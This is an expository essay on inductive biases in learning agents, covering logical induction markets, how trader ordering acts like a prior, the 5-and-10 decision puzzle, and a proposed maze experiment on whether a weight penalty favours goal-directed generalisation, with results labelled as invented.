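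Another step proposed in the agenda is to find the simplest toy setting in which a given failure on new inputs is the most probable result of training. Finding one would achieve more than explaining a failure afterwards. Correctly predicting the share of planners in an untested setup would be good evidence that researchers had identified the relevant biases.

### A market of traders

A 2026 proposal by a researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, uses a mathematical model of reasoning to study bias and preference together. The model comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) and describes how a reasoner can be uncertain about facts it could in principle work out.

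Ordinary probability theory doesn't let a reasoner be uncertain about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to calculate. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The statement 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every true statement of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares each day at prices the inductor sets, while a slow process of proof reveals which sentences are true. A trader that buys ten shares of a sentence at 60 cents each pays $6, and those shares are worth $10 once the sentence is proved.

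A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit them. Such a trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices eventually become logically consistent and reflect many patterns long before anyone can prove them.

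They also give an algorithm that produces these prices:

1. List all the traders in some order.
2. On day n, run the first n traders, limiting how much each can lose.
3. Combine their trades into one large trade, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trade can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The combined trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1, so it can't exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

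### How the order of traders acts as a bias

The algorithm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget b and gives the copy of the kth trader a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most that trader k can lose in total is therefore

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2^(1−k) dollars

where the sum runs over b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first trader can lose $1, the second 50 cents and the eleventh about a tenth of a cent. The first trader thus has as much to bet as all the others together.

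A simplified market illustrates the effect. Its price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their money. An optimist assigns probability 0.9 to every sentence of a certain kind, and a pessimist assigns 0.1. The trader listed first starts with $1 and the other with 50 cents. When a proof shows that one of these sentences is true, each trader's money changes in proportion to the probability it gave that sentence.

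| | Optimist first | Pessimist first |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the first sentence | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Optimist's money after the proof | $1.42 | $1.23 |
| Pessimist's money after the proof | $0.08 | $0.27 |
| Price of the next such sentence | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Before there is any evidence, changing the order moves the price by 27 percentage points. After one proof, the difference is about 10 points, and more proofs would reduce it further. The order acts much like a prior in Bayes' rule. It affects the result most when evidence is scarce, and its influence can last forever on a question that is never settled.

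Any order satisfies the criterion as long as the list includes every trader. The 2026 proposal therefore treats the order as an inductive bias that can be chosen freely while the system remains rational. It tentatively defines inductive biases as arbitrary rules about which beliefs a system explores first. This definition is narrower than the usual one in machine learning because it leaves out the optimizer, for example.

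### Choosing five dollars over ten

A trader's influence can become permanent when an agent uses the market to make decisions. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes a puzzle about an agent that wants money and can take $5 or $10. The agent might reason that, since it always maximises money, $5 would have to be the better choice if it took $5, and so take the $5.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10. The agent's utility is its winnings divided by ten, so $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. It takes the $5 if the logical inductor's market gives that choice a higher expected utility, and otherwise takes the $10.

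One trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition isn't met. It bets correctly that taking $5 would give a utility of 0.5, and wrongly that taking $10 would give 0. Market prices come to match both estimates, so the agent takes the $5. The correct bet pays what it should and the wrong one is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and the same thing happens the next day. Traders who know what $10 is worth have too little money to move the price, and they can't earn more because the agent never takes the $10.

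In the simplified market, suppose traders who say that taking the $10 is worth 0 hold a share w of the money, and traders who say it is worth 1 hold the rest. The expected utility of taking the $10 is then 1 − w, so the agent takes the $5 if w is more than one half.

Garrabrant's example gives one trader most of the money directly, but reordering the standard list can do the same, because infinitely many programs place the same trades. If ten programs that make the false bet come first, they hold 1 − 2^−10, or 99.9%, of the starting money. If ten programs that value both choices correctly come first instead, the agent takes the $10.

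Garrabrant considers a repair in which the agent takes each action at least a small fraction ε of the time. The false bets then sometimes count, the trader loses its money, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost always. But trying every action could be disastrous when some are dangerous. The repair also fails in a variant where the agent gets a much larger reward if the market predicts that it will take the $5. Always taking the $5 would earn about 0.105, but the exploring agent learns to take the $10 and earns about 0.01. When it explores, its action changes while the market's prediction stays the same, so it never learns that it would earn more if the market predicted it would take the $5.

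Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, replied that the basic example has a simpler fix. If the market gives probability 1 to everything already proven and follows elementary logic, the agent takes the $10. The problem remains for decisions whose consequences the agent can't prove and has to infer from experience.

### Whether this is a preference

Garrabrant treats the agent's choice as a failure. The 2026 proposal suggests instead that the agent has a built-in preference for $5, and that a utility function that ranks $10 higher is the wrong description of it. The agent will keep choosing $5 forever, as we would expect of something that prefers $5. On this reading, the order of the traders gives an agent something like a character, which would change if the order were different.

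The proposal applies the same idea to language models. Post-training biases a text predictor toward some continuations, and the proposal describes this bias as the beginning of a preference. This view is close to the persona account of post-training.

One reviewer objected that the argument covers only revealed preferences, which we infer from choices. The author answers that if preferences are a concept for predicting actions, revealed preferences are the only kind. If the agent's choice caused errors in its own predictions, some wealthy trader would push for the $10 and might eventually win.

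We can test whether an agent prefers $5 or has a false belief about $10 by making it take the $10 a few times. If it has a false belief, the bets supporting that belief are settled, their backers lose money, and the agent switches to $10. If it wants $5, it goes back to taking $5. Garrabrant's exploring agent switches, so its earlier behaviour is better explained by a mistake that it never had the chance to correct. An observer who can't intervene would predict its choices equally well with either explanation.

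The proposal also sketches how a predictor could come to act. Suppose that when the predictor believes it will do certain things, a device carries them out. The predictor can then learn that these beliefs come true because it holds them. The proposal calls such beliefs actions, and it defines a goal as a statement that the predictor considers likely and that depends on its actions. This creates a difficulty for logical inductors, whose beliefs converge over time. If choice consists of being uncertain about what one will do, a logical inductor loses its agency as it becomes more rational.

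### Limiting the market to simple traders

A logical inductor is much too powerful to be a realistic model of a learner. A program can calculate the nth binary digit of π in polynomial time, so some trader can calculate it and bet on the answer. To avoid being exploited, the inductor must get the nth digit right by about day n, for large enough n. The author expects a reasoner with limited resources to see no pattern in the digits and to give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each until it has time to calculate the digit.

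One proposal is to require only that no simple trader can exploit the market, and to list the traders in order of simplicity, which could be measured by the length of the shortest program for each trader. The author hopes that such a market would learn real patterns without having to learn arbitrary ones, but hasn't yet found a version that seems principled.

Program length alone probably wouldn't be enough. The binary digits of π look random, but a short program generates all of them, so the trader that bets on them is simple by this measure. To exclude it, the measure would also have to penalise running time, as Levin's does. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every trader, so researchers could instead list programs by their own length, which is easy to calculate.

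The author also admits that the model fits poorly with one of the main reasons for having biases, which is to save computation by ignoring unpromising ideas. The algorithm gives late traders almost no money but still has to simulate them. Gains that grow without limit still do so when divided by a trillion, so leaving out a trader with such gains could make the algorithm exploitable. The algorithm is computable but too slow to use in practice, and nobody knows a good way to approximate it. Garrabrant and colleagues also call it impractical and say that it isn't a decision-making algorithm.

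Other researchers have tried to add decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory of rational choice for agents that can't carry out every relevant calculation. According to *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, this theory is defined only for decisions one step ahead, so it doesn't yet cover the long-term planning that matters most for agency.

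The five-and-ten example assumes an agent that compares expected utilities, so it can show how bias affects an agent's choices but not whether learning produces an agent. A small market could come closer to testing that. Researchers could connect the market's beliefs to actions without building in a comparison of utilities, try every order of a few dozen simple traders or a large random sample of orders, and measure how goal-directed the resulting behaviour is. This kind of learning would favour agents if most orders led to consistent pursuit of some outcome, but not if only a few carefully chosen orders did.

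### An illustrative experiment

The illustrative design below combines several of these proposals to test whether a penalty on large weights makes training more likely to produce networks that pursue a goal in new situations. All its results are invented.

Each picture shows a mouse between two exits. A winding corridor leads from each exit, but only one reaches the cheese. The network chooses an exit, and a separate program then follows that corridor to its end. In all 500 training mazes, the correct exit is also closer to the cheese in a straight line. The networks learn from the correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning, so that their choices can't change their training data.

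A network can fit the training mazes perfectly by memorising the 500 answers, choosing the nearer exit, or tracing the corridors. The test uses 1,000 new mazes, and in half of them the nearer exit is wrong. The measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), calculated over all the test mazes together, with a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.

| Solution | Correct when the nearer exit is right | Correct when the nearer exit is wrong | MEG for reaching the cheese | MEG for taking the nearer exit |
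|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Nearer exit | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Traced corridors | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 200 random seeds, each of which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. For each seed, train one network without the penalty and one with it, keeping everything else the same.
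3. Stop each network when it answers every training maze correctly and its loss, not counting the penalty, falls below a fixed level.
4. Count the networks that choose the correct exit in at least 90% of the test mazes, which corresponds to a MEG of at least 0.37.

Suppose 60 of the 200 networks (30%) pass without the penalty and 96 (48%) pass with it. If we treat the two groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 27 percentage points. The penalty would then have made this training process more likely to produce cheese-directed behaviour. A narrow interval centred near zero would mean that the penalty had little effect on this task, and a clear fall would mean that it made the other solutions more likely.

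Two more groups of networks would check the test itself. Networks trained on mazes where the nearer exit is often wrong should pass. If they don't, this architecture may be unable to learn to trace corridors, and a low score in the main experiment would not be evidence about bias. Networks trained on random answers should score close to zero.

The stopping rule creates a likely confound. Networks with the penalty may need more steps to reach the same loss, so extra training could cause the difference. Researchers should save copies of each network throughout training and also compare the pairs after equal numbers of steps. Some networks with the penalty may never fit all the training mazes. If only 120 fit them, those may be the ones whose starting weights already favoured general solutions, so the comparison should include only pairs in which both networks fit all the mazes.

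A penalty on weights also tends to make a network's outputs less extreme. If the network chose exits at random according to its output probabilities, it would look less goal-directed even with the same ranking of exits. Having the network always take the exit it ranks highest avoids this.

The result would also depend on the chosen goal. A network that always takes the nearer exit would fail the test but get the maximum score if the goal were to take the nearer exit, so the researchers should report both scores. Neither score would show how a network chooses. To look for agent-like structure, the researchers could take a sample of the successful networks, find where each one represents the corridors, alter that representation, and check whether the network's choice changes accordingly. Random alterations would serve as a control.

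The saved copies could also show how early in training a network's final behaviour becomes predictable. Another version of the experiment would apply the penalty only during the first or last tenth of training. If the early penalty had nearly the same effect as a permanent one and the late penalty had none, the beginning of training would be a critical period for this behaviour.
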